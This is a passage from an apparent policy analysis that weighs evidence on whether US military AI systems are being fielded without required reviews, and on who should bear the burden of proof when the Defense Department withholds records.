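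### Claim 6: AI systems are now fielded without required reviews

Gallego warned that adversaries could manipulate "hastily fielded systems", and testing staff told GAO that the military services could use fast-track buying routes to avoid operational tests. Both warnings are about what could happen, whereas the claim is that it has happened.

The weakest form of this claim about practice is that at least one AI system has reached users since January 2025 without a review that a rule required. The best evidence for it is GAO's survey, in which four of ten offices had no requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets. The best evidence against it is sworn testimony that the department tests new Claude models before approving them. Both are weak evidence, so the verdict is undetermined.

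Much of the evidence that critics cite doesn't show that reviews were required. The Responsible AI tenets aren't a department instruction, the law doesn't explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track programs, and Directive 3000.09 arguably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. Much military AI could therefore reach users with little review and without anyone breaking a rule. Critics might do better to argue that too few reviews are required, which they can support from the texts alone. The sworn testimony is also limited because it covers only one company's models.

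The weak form is also little evidence of erosion, because it would probably be true under any administration. If 100 systems needed a review and each had an independent 1 percent chance of missing it, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent. The word "now" implies that systems miss reviews more often than they used to. Testing that would require comparing the share that missed a review in 2024 with the share in 2026, but nobody has published either figure.

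The list of required reviews may also be changing. NSPM-11 ordered standard methods for testing high-security AI systems within 120 days, so they were due in early October 2026, according to Small Wars Journal. The methods go to White House officials, so their absence from public websites doesn't show that anyone missed the deadline. If the department has made them a condition for fielding, a system that had passed every required review in September could lack one by December.

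The planned Autonomous Warfare Command raises a harder problem because it is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, as Vincent reports, and to have some of the powers of a military service. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 applies to combatant commands in general. But its paragraph on who must design and test autonomous weapons names the secretaries of the military departments, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies. It doesn't name the head of the new command, a post that didn't exist when the directive was written. If the command buys its own weapons before anyone amends that paragraph, officials could argue about who must test them, and a weapon might miss a review without anyone deciding to skip it.

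Two sets of records could change the verdict. The first covers approvals, waivers and exemptions. If an auditor found a fielded autonomous weapon with none of these on record, that would show the weak form of the claim. The second covers the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the Department of Defense directive created with a chair and a charter approved by the under secretary for policy. The group's charter, its meeting dates and the number of weapons it discussed each year would show whether this part of the process is operating. A requester could ask for all three without asking for any weapon's name.

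### Who bears the burden of proof

Claims 3, 5 and 6 remain undetermined mainly because the department hasn't released the relevant records or investigators haven't collected them. Each side thinks this should count in its favor.

Critics argue that the department should not get the benefit of the doubt for what it keeps secret. The department holds the staffing tables, approvals and test reports and decides which to release. If observers treated silence as a sign that all is well, the department could improve its reputation by publishing less. Toh and Ayoub add that Congress often lacks basic facts too.

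Defenders answer that missing public evidence is normal in military matters. No army publishes the error rate of its targeting software, and doing so would help enemies evade it. The department would look much the same from outside whether its reviews were excellent or worthless. Defenders argue that the people who need to know can still find out, because congressional committees receive classified reports and auditors with clearances can read the files.

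Some evidence suggests that Congress sees more than the public, and sooner. Senators ordered the audit of DOT&E's reorganization through a committee report, and GAO briefed Congress on its preliminary observations in May 2026, a month before the public could read the results. The waiver notices required since December 2025 also go to committees whose members can act on them.

However, observers can't assume that Congress received a document just because a law required it. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 marked 28 defense organizations for workforce cuts, and GAO found that at least three of them had not given Congress the required explanation of why and how, according to Defense One. This happened on an unclassified matter where the law was clear, although most of the organizations may well have complied and an auditor caught those that didn't.

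Toh and Ayoub raise the further difficulty that many of the systems are proprietary, so even the Pentagon may lack the data it would need to check them. An Air Force response to GAO's survey described the same obstacle with industry models. If only the vendor has the information, a security clearance doesn't help, and the defenders' assurance that somebody inside has looked may be wrong even if it is sincere.

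Whoever makes a factual claim, whether critic or defender, should bear the burden of proving it. When neither can show the safeguard's state at two dates, the verdict is undetermined, even if secrecy explains why the evidence is missing. Critics may find this unfair, since the department can keep a true accusation undetermined forever by withholding one table. But the alternative is to treat a missing record as proof of misconduct, which would blame careful offices along with careless ones.

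For decisions about money and authority, however, the burden of proof belongs to the department, because somebody has to act before the facts are known. A committee deciding whether to give Autonomous Warfare Command its own buying powers can withhold them until the department shows that reviews take place, without having to prove that reviews have lapsed. The department can produce that evidence far more easily than anyone else, in a closed session if necessary.

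The benefit of the doubt should also depend on what the department is withholding. An enemy could obviously use error rates and the names of secret weapons, but would gain almost nothing from knowing how many people work in the Responsible AI Division or how often a council met. A bare count of waivers is a closer case, since a sudden jump might reveal a rush to deploy something new, but the department could publish it a year late. In 2019 a spokesperson told a reporter that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, and nobody seems to have argued that the answer endangered anyone.
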